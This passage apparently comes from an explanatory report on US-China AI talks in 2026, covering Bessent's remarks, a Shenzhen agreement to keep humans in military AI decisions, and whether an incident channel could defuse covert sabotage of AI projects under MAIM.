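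Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition (2026)*, which reports his remarks, also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because, by his own account, he wanted to preserve American leadership.

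After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved, AsiaOne reports. This could prevent an automated system from starting a war by mistake, but it doesn't restrict a president who personally orders a strike on a bunker. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

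Of these measures, the incident channel comes closest to addressing hardening. A report from CISS warns that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. If both governments agreed to use the channel this way, a builder whose training run failed could ask what had happened before retaliating, and one about to start digging could explain why. But under MAIM, covert sabotage is supposed to pass for ordinary failure, so a government that had carried it out would have strong reason to use the channel to deny it.
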